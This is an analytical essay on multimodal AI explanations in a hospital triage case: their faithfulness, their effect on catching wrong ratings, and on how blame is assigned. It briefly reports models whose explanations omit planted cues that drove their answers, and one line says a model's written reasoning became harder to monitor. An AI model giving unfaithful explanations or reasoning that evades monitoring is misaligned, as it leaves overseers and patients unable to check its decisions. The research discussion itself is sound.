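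Suppose an auditor thinks, before seeing any explanation, that there is a 50 per cent chance the X-ray drove the rating. The text generator and the heat map use the same image features, and the developer trained the text generator on radiologists' reasons, which are nearly always about the lungs. Both might then point to the lungs in 95 per cent of cases where the X-ray drove the rating and in 90 per cent of cases where it didn't. Seeing them agree would raise the auditor's estimate to only 51 per cent. If two independent methods agreed on the lungs in 90 per cent of cases where the X-ray drove the rating and in 20 per cent of cases where it didn't, the estimate would rise to 82 per cent.

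Explanations like Park's resemble the first situation. Even two tools that share nothing can agree for a bad reason. In Agarwal's pneumonia example, a heat map over the lungs and highlighted symptoms in the report together look like a sound diagnosis, whether or not the model used the X-ray. If the heat map shows attention weights, it is even weaker evidence, because researchers have changed such weights in language models without changing the predictions.

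The most important figure is how often the heat map and the sentence both point to the lungs when removing the X-ray leaves the score unchanged. A hospital can estimate it by collecting such cases and counting. If both nearly always point to the lungs, the nurse can learn almost nothing from their agreement about whether the X-ray affected the score.

### What partly faithful explanations can still reveal

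Supporters can reply that explanations don't have to be faithful every time to expose a fault. In the polygon experiment, Qwen2.5-VL's answers followed the image marks 44 times, and four of the explanations, or about 9 per cent, mentioned the marks. If a triage model's explanations disclosed a fault at that rate, a developer who read them for 50 affected patients would have a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing the fault disclosed at least once, provided that each disclosure was independent of the others.

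Readers can also detect a fault that an explanation doesn't mention. Balasubramanian and colleagues found explanations that argued for the right answer and then abruptly gave the wrong one. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, but then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader who knew nothing about the planted cue could see that something had gone wrong. However, such contradictions were less common with image cues, which explanations were also less likely to mention.

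This reply is convincing for developers and auditors, who see many cases. It is much less convincing for the patient, who has only one explanation. If explanations mention the fault 9 per cent of the time, there is a 91 per cent chance that the patient's explanation leaves it out. Reading more explanations also doesn't reveal a factor that they never mention, as may be the case with gender. The benefit could shrink as models change, too. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

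### What would settle the question for one system

None of these studies can show whether a particular hospital's explanations are faithful, because the results vary so much with the model and the task. The hospital would have to test its own system, and it should decide beforehand what counts as a pass. A reasonable standard for the triage system would have three parts:

- When an explanation names an input as important, removing that input changes the score by at least an agreed amount, with several different replacements.
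- When removing an input changes the score by that amount, the explanation names it.
- When testers plant a cue that changes the rating, the explanation mentions the cue, including cues that would embarrass the developer.

The test cases should include wrong ratings, since those end up in court. If the explanations passed on all of 300 randomly chosen cases, the true failure rate would very likely be below 1 per cent. The result would hold only for the version tested, so an update to the model would require a new test.

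Passing the test wouldn't prove that the explanation describes the model's internal steps. Behaviour consistent with the stated reasoning is necessary for that but not sufficient, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. But a court may not need such proof if it only wants to know which evidence affected the decision.

An average doesn't show whether the explanation given to a single patient is accurate. If the hospital stored the inputs and the model version, an expert can rerun the case and check that explanation. Some explanations are easy to check this way. For "Without your X-ray, the system would not have rated you as low risk", the expert can remove the X-ray again, using the same replacement, and see whether the rating changes. "The cough sounded mild" fails this test if the score stays at 0.80 when the recording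 is removed.

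## Do combined explanations help people notice wrong decisions?

An expert can rerun the triage model months later, but the nurse had only the rating and the explanation that came with it, a heat map and a sentence. If such explanations usually help people notice wrong ratings, it may be reasonable to expect the nurse to have noticed this one. If they don't, we can infer little about how carefully the nurse worked from the fact that the nurse saw one.

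Studies of explanation formats measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- Satisfaction is whether people like an explanation or find it useful.
- Trust is whether they believe the AI's advice, usually according to a questionnaire.
- Understanding is whether they know how the AI reached its output. Many studies ask people only whether they feel they understand.
- Correct acceptance or rejection is whether they follow the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

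Only the last outcome shows whether people notice wrong decisions, and even then a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose the triage system is right about 90 of 100 patients. A nurse who accepts every rating is right 90 per cent of the time without noticing a single error. A better measure is how much more often people accept right advice than wrong advice:

$$\text{discernment} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{advice right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{advice wrong})$$

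A nurse who accepts every rating scores 0, and one who accepts only the correct ratings scores 1. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance.

### Guessing whether a model answered correctly

Park and colleagues asked people to guess whether their model had answered correctly. The model had answered half the questions correctly, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| What people saw | Questions about photographs (VQA-X) | Activities (ACT-X) |
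|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Written reason | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| General description and heat map | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Written reason and heat map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The combination of a reason and a heat map did best on both datasets. However, people saw the correct answer but not the model's. If they had seen both, they could have compared them and scored 100 per cent. The test therefore measured how well people could work out the model's answer from its explanation. For example, if the correct activity is "mowing lawn" and the written reason mentions a vacuum cleaner, people can tell that the model was wrong. The nurse couldn't have done this, because nobody had told them that the patient had pneumonia.

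The test also had no condition with only a heat map, so we can't tell whether the combination is better than a heat map alone. On VQA-X, a general description with a heat map did better than a written reason without one, which suggests that the heat map contributed a good deal. The main paper doesn't give the number of participants. All the scores are multiples of 0.5 per cent, which would fit 200 judgements per condition. If there were 200, the 4 percentage points gained by adding the heat map on ACT-X could easily be due to chance.

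### Charts, text and speech

In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) had 375 people rate the credibility of online claims from 1 to 100. Each person rated four claims, and a rating counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale. Five groups saw or heard an AI system's assessment, which included the probability that the claim was true and how many web articles supported it. A sixth group had no AI help.

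| Format | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

Adding charts to text or speech (a synthetic voice reading the same text) made no significant difference, and charts alone were not significantly better than no AI. This may be because the text and speech named the right category, such as "somewhat credible", while the charts gave percentages that people had to interpret.

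These results can't show whether any format helps people notice errors, because the AI's assessment was always right. Anyone who copied it would have scored 100 per cent. Participants agreed with the AI more as they went on, and their accuracy rose from 35.5 per cent on the first claim to 63.2 per cent on the fourth. If the AI were sometimes wrong, this growing agreement would lead to over-reliance. The comparison with the sixth group also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of getting the AI's answer.

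Trust and perceived usability didn't differ significantly between the formats. Accuracy can therefore change a lot while trust and satisfaction stay about the same.

There is little other evidence on spoken explanations. *Investor decision making* (2022) found that spoken information served private investors worse than visual information, especially when it contained numbers. The study used financial data rather than AI explanations, but it suggests that the advantage of speech may not hold for a triage score or a list of percentages. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) suggests that speech may increase engagement and trust while text supports closer analysis, but its results come from simulations. All three studies are about spoken words or data, and none tested replaying the part of a recording that had influenced an AI's decision, so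 they can't show whether hearing the patient's cough again would help the nurse notice a wrong rating.

### Doctors checking an AI's reading of chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the triage case, reported in *Fool Me Once?*. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both.

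Beforehand, three radiologists had judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how medically correct its explanations were. The second rating is unusual because, as Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues point out, researchers have studied wrong advice but largely neglected wrong explanations. The radiologists did not rate faithfulness, which is different from medical correctness.

Across all the X-rays, accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four conditions, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a written reason were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both formats and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. Adding a heat map seems to have limited the over-reliance that text caused. But Kayser and colleagues don't report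 that people who saw both formats caught significantly more wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation.

Whether an explanation helped also depended on whether its correctness matched that of the suggestion. Kayser and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| | AI suggestion is wrong | AI suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is less correct | Revealing: the poor explanation exposes the error | Confusing: the poor explanation casts doubt on good advice |
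| Explanation is more correct | Misleading: the sound explanation hides the error | Convincing: the sound explanation supports good advice |

In the revealing and convincing cases taken together, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heat map alone. This is the best evidence that combined explanations can help people judge advice. The combination's benefit in these cases remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, although some of the study's other effects were no longer significant.

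In the confusing and misleading cases, people were generally more accurate without an explanation. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points with heat maps and text together, although the second drop was not quite significant. Text alone was especially harmful in the misleading case, where it made people about 10 points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than they were with no explanation.

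The nurse could be facing the misleading case. Wrong suggestions in this experiment generally came with less correct explanations, but some came with fairly sound ones. If the triage system's developer made its sentences describe the X-ray more accurately without making the ratings more accurate, wrong ratings could become harder to notice. Combined explanations did well only when the explanation got worse as the advice got worse, and the nurse can't know whether that holds for the patient at the desk.

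Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, they ranked text first, the combination second, no explanation third and heat maps last, but text led to the most over-reliance. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate.

### Showing what each modality suggests

Another way to explain a multimodal decision is to show what the AI would conclude from each input alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people, who judged whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photos, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, and others also saw the separate verdicts, written explanations or both. The overall verdict was right 75 per cent of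 the time.

| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Discernment | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 0.12 | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 0.08 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 0.12 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 0.13 | 66.9% |

(The discernment scores are calculated from the published figures before rounding.)

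Discernment hardly changed between the overall verdict alone and the fullest display, although the last column shows that people made 5.1 percentage points more correct decisions with the fullest display. They accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice, which raised their accuracy because most of the advice was right. Accepting all of it would have raised their accuracy further, to 75 per cent.

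Showing the separate verdicts reduced the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent, averaged over displays with and without explanations. Explanations had no significant effect on that rate and didn't help people tell right advice from wrong advice.

The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the photos and the specifications led to the same verdict. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was equally accurate whether or not the two agreed. Participants couldn't have known this, and agreement probably is a good sign in many real systems, so it's understandable that they found it reassuring. It is more worrying that they didn't change their decisions when the verdicts conflicted, because a hospital would most want a nurse to notice a conflict.

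In the triage case, the system would have kept the patient in hospital based on either the X-ray or the note alone, but it rated the patient low-risk when it combined them. A nurse who saw all three results would have a strong reason to call a doctor. The car experiment can't show whether nurses would react to a case like this, because one of the two separate verdicts always matched the overall one. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and stating what it means for the system's reliability. That seems sensible, but they have not yet tested it.

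### Feeling informed without catching more errors

Many studies measure only what people say about explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and heat maps from seven AI systems, with and without explanatory text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised average ratings on five-point scales from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. A statistical analysis linked nearly all of the increase in trust to the increase in understanding.

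This was perceived understanding, because participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works" but weren't tested on whether they did. They also didn't have to accept or reject any advice. The text may have raised trust for reasons unrelated to understanding. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so its explanation of a heat map for faulty circuit boards ended with the claim that such maps had helped inspectors find 93 per cent of defects instead of 82. That claim is closer to a recommendation than an explanation, and a hospital's supplier would have good reason to add one.

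An explanation can improve one of the four outcomes without improving another. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations made an AI system seem more reliable, but trust fell slightly, possibly by chance. Participants in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) often treated "understandable" decisions as fair ones. A patient who made the same mistake might decide not to contest a rating just because its explanation was clear.

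Preferences also vary by task. Kayser's clinicians liked text best and heat maps least, but text wasn't the format that helped them most. Robbemond and colleagues cite an experiment on estimating how long news articles take to read, in which people preferred graphics but did better with text. A hospital that chose its display from a staff satisfaction survey could easily pick a less helpful format.

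### Experience with AI and with the task

In Truss and colleagues' experiment, people with the least experience of AI explanations gained most from the added text. In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, people guessed geographical locations with help from an AI, and the effect of the explanation format depended on their experience and openness to new things. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of written explanation for decisions such as loan refusals. Contrastive explanations, which Miller's survey had described as natural, were not generally the easiest to understand or the most popular. People's ratings depended on the situation, their characteristics and how much mental effort the explanation took.

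Experience with the task probably matters more than experience with AI for catching errors. The circuit-board inspectors knew what a good board looks like, so a heat map gave them a place to check. Kayser's participants could look at a marked part of an X-ray and form their own opinion. A front-desk nurse may not be able to read the X-ray, in which case the heat map shows where the evidence is without helping the nurse assess it. The nurse could much more easily check a sentence like "the note says no fever" by taking the patient's temperature. A combination that helped doctors therefore may not help nurses.

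### Why combining formats might help or harm

Supporters of combined explanations argue that they help because each format adds information the others lack. If so, combined explanations should improve discernment. Kayser's results fit this prediction when the correctness of the explanation matched that of the advice. Park's results also fit, although participants in that study knew the correct answer. The car experiment's results don't fit, perhaps because its displays added verdicts and arguments but didn't mark anything in the photos for people to check.

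Another explanation concerns mental load, the demand a task places on working memory. According to cognitive load theory, working memory is limited, but people can take in more if some of the information is visual and some is spoken. Pictures with speech should therefore work better than pictures with text. In Robbemond's experiment, charts with speech scored 55.3 per cent and charts with text 49.6 per cent, which is consistent with this prediction. But speech alone did just as well as charts with speech, so there was no sign that combining visual and spoken information helped.

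More formats can also add to the reader's mental load. Kayser's participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, though time isn't a direct measure of load. In the triage case, the nurse accepted the rating after four seconds, which isn't long enough to read a sentence and compare it with a heat map. Mishra and colleagues made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car. Experiments like these probably show what explanations can do for people who have time to read them, and staff in a crowded emergency department may benefit less.

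The third possibility is that fluent text persuades people. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Persuasion should make people accept more advice, right or wrong, while their discernment stays about the same. This happened in the car experiment, and it fits the over-reliance that text alone caused among Kayser's clinicians. Persuasion would also explain why people like text so much.

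Of the three accounts, I think persuasion has the strongest support for written explanations, because it predicted the results of the two experiments that included wrong advice. Persuasion isn't always harmful, and *Adjust for Trust* proposes giving people supporting explanations only when their trust is low, so that they stop rejecting good advice. But persuasion can't help the nurse notice a wrong rating.

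### What experiment would settle it

A better experiment would have nurses make triage decisions without being told the correct diagnosis. It would vary whether the AI's rating was right, whether the explanation was faithful, and whether the rating came with no explanation, one format of explanation or several. Another group would get no AI advice, so that researchers could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of explaining it. The experiment would measure satisfaction, trust, tested understanding and discernment separately.

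A few extra conditions could distinguish between the mechanisms:

| If the cause is | Then |
|---|---|
| Complementary content | A heat map and a sentence should raise discernment more when they carry different information than when they repeat each other |
| Mental load | The benefit of extra formats should shrink when nurses have only a few seconds |
| Persuasion | Fluent text that gives no real reason should raise acceptance of right and wrong ratings about as much as a real explanation does |

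The experiment would also have to be large, because only wrong ratings show whether people catch errors. If nurses rejected 40 per cent of wrong ratings without an explanation and 50 per cent with a combined one, researchers would need about 385 decisions on wrong ratings in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The car experiment had 240. Getting 385 would take 1,540 decisions per condition if the system were wrong 25 per cent of the time, and 7,700 if it were wrong a more realistic 5 per cent of the time. The real numbers would probably be higher, since decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar.

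Researchers could save time by making the AI wrong more often, but nurses who see an error for every fourth patient may become more suspicious than they would be at work. A hospital could avoid this by running the experiment over several months with the AI's usual error rate. The experiment would have to use recorded cases, since nobody should deliberately give real patients wrong ratings.

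## Do explanations change whom people hold responsible?

A jury or a regulator may read an explanation when deciding who was at fault, even if it didn't help the nurse notice the wrong rating. The three positions imply different effects on blame. If combined explanations make AI decisions more accountable, they should direct blame towards the people behind the system. Critics expect some of the blame to move to the AI system or the nurse instead. On the third position, an explanation should affect whom people blame only if it contains facts they use to assign blame.

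### A one-sentence reason

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) provides the most direct evidence, from three experiments with 209, 406 and 538 US participants. In the first, a junior software developer called Taylor applies for a job, and the firm's AI system rejects her. Some participants read only about the rejection. Others also read a reason, either that she lacked the necessary experience or that she was a woman.

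The other two experiments were set in a hospital emergency department and resemble the triage case. Taylor arrives after three days of symptoms, an AI system classifies her as non-critical, and she waits for eight hours. In one version a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, and in another Taylor dies. The neutral reason for the classification was that she had no pre-existing conditions. The discriminatory reason was her sex or, in some versions of the third experiment, that Taylor was African American.

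Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and its deployer (the firm or the hospital) deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme). They rated each one separately, so they could blame all three heavily or none of them. The researchers left "blame" undefined because they wanted participants to use their own sense of the word.

| Experiment | Reason given | AI system | Developer | Deployer |
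|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hiring | None | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| | Neutral | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| | Discriminatory | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |
| 2: hospital | None | 3.62 | 4.27 | 4.74 |
| | Neutral | 3.04 | 3.96 | 4.54 |
| | Discriminatory | 3.71 | 4.96 | 5.06 |
| 3: hospital | None | 3.05 | 3.88 | 4.65 |
| | Neutral | 3.19 | 4.02 | 4.69 |
| | Discriminatory | 3.17 | 4.88 | 4.93 |

The neutral reason did not significantly change how much people blamed anyone in any of the experiments. It raised blame for the developer slightly in two experiments and lowered it in one. The precision-weighted average of these three differences is almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. A short neutral reason therefore probably has little effect on how much people blame a developer, and the result for deployers is similar.

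The result for the AI system is less certain. People blamed it about a quarter of a point less on average when it gave a neutral reason, and the margin of error only just includes zero. These experiments do not support the researchers' earlier worry that explanations would shift blame onto the AI, and explanations may even reduce the blame it receives.

Reading a reason barely changed how much participants' answers varied. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the developer's blame was 1.88 without a reason and 1.86 with a neutral one, and the other two experiments also show only small changes. If the reason had led some participants to blame the developer more and others less, the average could have stayed the same, but the answers would have been more spread out.

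### What the reason revealed

The discriminatory reason had a large effect. Compared with no reason, it raised the developer's blame by 1.7 points in the first experiment, 0.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Lima and colleagues measured the size of such effects with a statistic called partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{reason}}}{SS_{\text{reason}} + SS_{\text{rest}}}$$

In the first experiment, the reason people read accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in how much they blamed the developer, 8 per cent for the deployer and 1 per cent for the AI system. The result for the AI system could easily be due to chance. The remaining variation was among people who read the same version.

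In the two hospital experiments, the discriminatory reason raised the deployer's blame by only about 0.3 points compared with no reason. Neither increase was significant by itself, although the effect across all three experiments was. Lima and colleagues suggest that people see the developer as controlling what a system bases its decisions on, and the deployer as controlling whether to use it and so how much harm it can do. Another explanation is that the hospital's rating had less room to rise, because participants already gave it about 4.7 out of 6 when they read no reason.

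Blame shifted when participants learned that the system had turned someone away because of her sex or race, but simply receiving an explanation made little difference. On this evidence, a law that only required a reason for every triage rating would leave blame roughly where it was. Participants might well have reacted the same way to an audit or a leaked email that revealed the same thing, but the experiments didn't test this. The effect therefore can't be credited to explanations as such, and could equally be cited as a reason to keep records.

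Discrimination is also unusually easy to judge. Most readers already know that sex is a bad reason to reject a job applicant, so they need no further information to see that someone did wrong. An explanation such as "The rating depended mainly on the lower left lung" describes nothing that readers would recognise as breaking a rule. If people assign blame based on information that shows a rule was broken, most heat maps probably contain too little of it to have any effect.

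Developers have an incentive to offer explanations that reduce their blame. In the hiring experiment, the developer's average blame was 5.25 when the reason was the applicant's sex and 3.78 when it was her lack of experience. If a system really did discriminate, an explanation that cited experience could lower its developer's blame by about a point and a half. Lima and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the mere presence of an explanation had no effect, since a developer who wanted to avoid blame would have to design one for that purpose. This seems too optimistic, because a text generator trained on reasons that people find sensible will tend to produce the harmless reason even if nobody intends to deceive. Participants in these experiments also had no cause to doubt what they read.

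A court may also disagree with the public about which reasons are wrong. Lima and colleagues chose race for the third experiment partly because doctors can lawfully use it in some decisions about kidney disease. Participants rated the lawful reasons about as unfair as the illegal ones. A hospital that published a lawful but unpopular reason could therefore still attract a good deal of blame.

Participants also rated each party's duty, meaning how responsible it was for ensuring that the decision was correct. The type of reason had little or no effect on these ratings. In all three experiments, participants assigned more duty to the developer and the deployer, with averages above 4, than to the AI system, which averaged around 3. These results don't suggest that explanations help clarify who must prevent the next mistake.

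Unlike the triage case, the hospital stories don't include a nurse who accepts the AI's classification, so the experiments can't show whether displaying a reason makes the nurse look more careless. Participants also didn't rate how much the patient was to blame, although reasons like "you lack experience" or "the patient did not report a fever" seem to encourage such blame.

### Experiments with a person beside the machine

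An older experiment, Kim and Hinds's *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), did find that explanations change how people assign blame when they work with a robot. According to Lima and colleagues, people blamed the robot's users less when the robot explained why it had made a mistake.

The two findings may not conflict, because they involve different kinds of explanation. In the hiring and hospital stories, the explanation justified a decision as though nothing had gone wrong. Explaining a mistake means admitting it and giving a cause, which may clear a bystander who would otherwise be a suspect. If this is right, the sentence the nurse saw on the night ("the lungs appear clear") would do little to help the nurse in court, but a later statement that the system had misread a short note might help much more. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of explanation.

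In a master's thesis, *The blame game*, Schneider (2023) studied decisions that a manager and an AI system make together. People tended to blame the manager more than the AI, and how they divided the blame didn't differ significantly between an explainable system and an opaque one. A thesis deserves less weight than three preregistered or replicated experiments would, but this one does include a human decision-maker, and its findings agree with those of Lima and colleagues.

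Information about who was in charge seems to matter more than a reason for the output. In an experiment that NC State University describes, participants usually blamed a robot for an error if they had read that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it. In their third experiment, Lima and colleagues told some participants that the hospital's AI had learned how to prioritise patients without explicit rules from its developers. This barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had over the decision, and it had no significant effect on blame. Many people can't interpret technical facts about how a model learned, but a description of someone's job is easier to understand.

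### Text, image or sound

No published experiment seems to compare how text, image and sound versions of the same explanation affect whom people hold responsible. Lima and colleagues used only short sentences and left other kinds of explanation to future research. The closest evidence comes from experiments on AI systems and robots that look, talk or seem human to varying degrees. These experiments are relevant because spoken explanations usually use a human voice and often the word "I".

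*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether a personality alone makes people blame an AI more. In one experiment, 163 participants read about systems that had done something clearly wrong, such as giving people of high status priority for COVID-19 vaccines. In half of the cases, the system had a name, Tay, and a biography. It described a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee and hiking, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*, none of which bears on who should get a vaccine. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the AI's fault at 3.03 when it had a biography and 2.36 when it didn't. They didn't blame the people involved any less, and their blame ratings for the programmers and the company were slightly, though not significantly, higher when the AI had a personality.

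People can also blame robots that talk. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had failed a scavenger hunt and so lost a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and 65 per cent later said that it was at least partly to blame. The researchers expected such blame to increase as robots gain language and social abilities. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the blame was due to speech, since Robovie also looked like a person and had cost people money.

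People who share a task with the machine react less consistently. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people guided aircraft in a computer game with help from an AI teammate. The human-like teammates had a face and spoke a greeting, while the machine-like ones had a mechanical picture and stayed silent. Overall, participants blamed the two types about equally when they had the same military rank. On hard missions, they blamed low-ranking human-like teammates less than low-ranking machine-like ones, by 0.73 points out of 7. This is the opposite of what Joo found, but it depends on rank, and participants' ratings of who was a leader or a follower suggest that they barely registered the ranks.

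Participants in that game were also more willing to follow a teammate with a face and a voice. Gall and Stanton gave all the teammates the same error rates, but the odds that participants accepted a recommendation were about a third lower for the machine-like ones. A friendly voice could therefore make the nurse more likely to accept a wrong rating, whatever its effect on blame afterwards.

In *Who Is to Blame?* (Matsui and Koike, 2021), 319 participants played an online guessing game with a partner that was shown as a human, a robot, a dog or an angel, or had no picture. The partner always used the same synthetic voice. After three rounds, it announced that one of them had made a mistake, without revealing which. The partner's appearance didn't significantly change how responsible participants held it, but they held themselves less responsible with the robot than with the angel. If such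 pictures affect the nurse, they may change how guilty the nurse feels.

Human likeness also involves several qualities. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), 48 people played a game for money against a human, a small talking robot and a silent computer. When participants won less than expected, they held the three opponents about equally responsible on average. But participants who thought the robot was better at planning and acting saw it as less of a cause of the result, while those who thought it was better able to feel held it more responsible. A voice that makes a triage system seem clever could therefore have a different effect from one that makes it seem caring.

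If this research extends to explanations, a spoken sentence such as "I listened to your cough and I wasn't worried" may lead outside observers to blame the system more than a printed "low risk: cough recording" would. A heat map seems the least likely to have this effect, because people don't see it as a person. Both predictions are guesses. Joo's experiment conveyed the personality in writing, so wording may matter more than voice. A hospital can avoid the risk with little effort by leaving names, feelings and the first person out of both spoken and written explanations.

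### When the blame has to add up

People can blame an AI system more without blaming anyone else less. Suppose someone rates the nurse, the hospital and the developer at 5 out of 6 each for blame, and the AI at 0. After hearing a friendly spoken explanation, the same person raises the AI to 3 and leaves the others at 5. The AI's share of the total blame rises from 0 to 17 per cent, and each of the other shares falls from 33 to 28 per cent. Researchers who asked for percentages could conclude that the AI had become a scapegoat, even though the person blames the others as much as before.

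Joo's results fit this pattern. The company's blame didn't fall when participants rated each party separately. In another experiment, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a young child, then divided 100 per cent of the blame between five parties. When the AI had a personality, its share was 10.2 per cent instead of 5.8, and the company's was 23.2 instead of 29.5. Joo tested these differences only in the direction she had predicted, and neither would reach the usual threshold for significance in a test that allowed for either direction. The company's share fell by more than the AI's rose, so the need for shares to add up to 100 doesn't account for all of the change, but the evidence that people excused the company is weak.

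Courts sometimes require fault to be divided into shares, and they can't assign a share to the AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told the participants that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

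In the triage case, a juror might begin by assigning 40 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 to the hospital, 10 to the nurse and 20 to the AI. If the juror then divides the AI's 20 per cent among the other three in proportion to their shares, the nurse ends up with 12.5. If the juror gives it all to the nurse for being the one using the AI, the nurse ends up with 30. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "leakage" for cases where people shift the AI's fault to the user or the victim. They found it in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it. That range is too wide to tell us much about how common leakage is.

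Even a small share of fault can cost a victim a lot of money, depending on the legal rule. Under comparative negligence, a patient who lost $100,000 and was 1 per cent at fault could still recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, the same patient gets nothing, so a juror who shifted one percentage point of fault from the AI to the patient for not mentioning a fever could wipe out the whole claim. When the researchers explained such rules and showed the resulting payments, participants rarely changed their percentages enough to cross the threshold for recovering damages.

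If the results from Joo and from Nguyen and colleagues both hold, a human-like explanation could raise the AI's share of responsibility, and some of that share could then shift to the nurse or the patient when the court removes the AI. The developer who chose the voice would be the most likely to benefit. However, Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary explanations, and Joo's participants weren't deciding a lawsuit.

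### A shift in blame need not be an improvement

None of these experiments can show that an explanation improved people's judgements, because none set a correct answer. In the guessing game, the round failed whatever the participants chose. In Kawai's game, the partner made its choices in a random order. If nobody was at fault, there was no right party for people to blame.

The average opinion can't serve as the correct answer either. In the two hospital experiments, participants blamed the hospital more when the patient died than when she recovered (5.16 compared with 4.40, and 5.17 compared with 4.35), even though the hospital had done the same thing in both versions. Philosophers disagree about whether luck should affect blame, so this may not be a mistake. But if the outcome alone can change blame ratings by three quarters of a point, a change of that size after an explanation isn't evidence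 that people understood the case better.

A proper test needs cases in which the party at fault is known in advance. The triage case could supply two, with the same patient, inputs, rating and injury:

- The developer's contract required it to test the system on patients with short notes. It skipped the test, which would have shown that the system often misses pneumonia in such patients. The hospital used the system as instructed.
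- The developer ran the test, warned the hospital, and supplied a check that stops a nurse from discharging a patient whose note is too short. The hospital switched the check off to shorten its queues.

In both versions the nurse follows the hospital's procedure. A panel of lawyers and clinicians would read everything beforehand, and the researchers would keep the two versions only if the panel agreed on who was at fault in each.

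The model is the same in both versions, so a faithful explanation of the rating is the same too. People who saw only the heat map, the sentence and the sound excerpt could not tell the versions apart. Volunteers would therefore also need a case file like the one a court would see, with the contract, the test reports and the log of changed settings among less important papers. The experiment could then show whether an explanation helps them use the file or distracts them from it. Volunteers who notice that a test is missing should respond to it, since Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer heavily for inadequate testing.

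The measure would resemble the discernment score for accepting advice. It is the average blame of a party when it was at fault, minus its average blame when it wasn't. Suppose these were the results for the developer, on the scale from 0 to 6:

| What volunteers see | Developer skipped the test | Hospital switched off the check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case file only | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
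| Case file, heat map and sentence | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Case file and an account of the tests and checks | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The heat map and sentence lower blame of the developer by one point without making people better at telling whether the developer deserved any. A researcher who had run only the version with the switched-off check would have seen blame of an innocent developer fall from 3.5 to 2.5 and might have reported that the explanation worked. The account of the tests and checks does help people judge responsibility, because it moves blame in opposite directions in the two versions.

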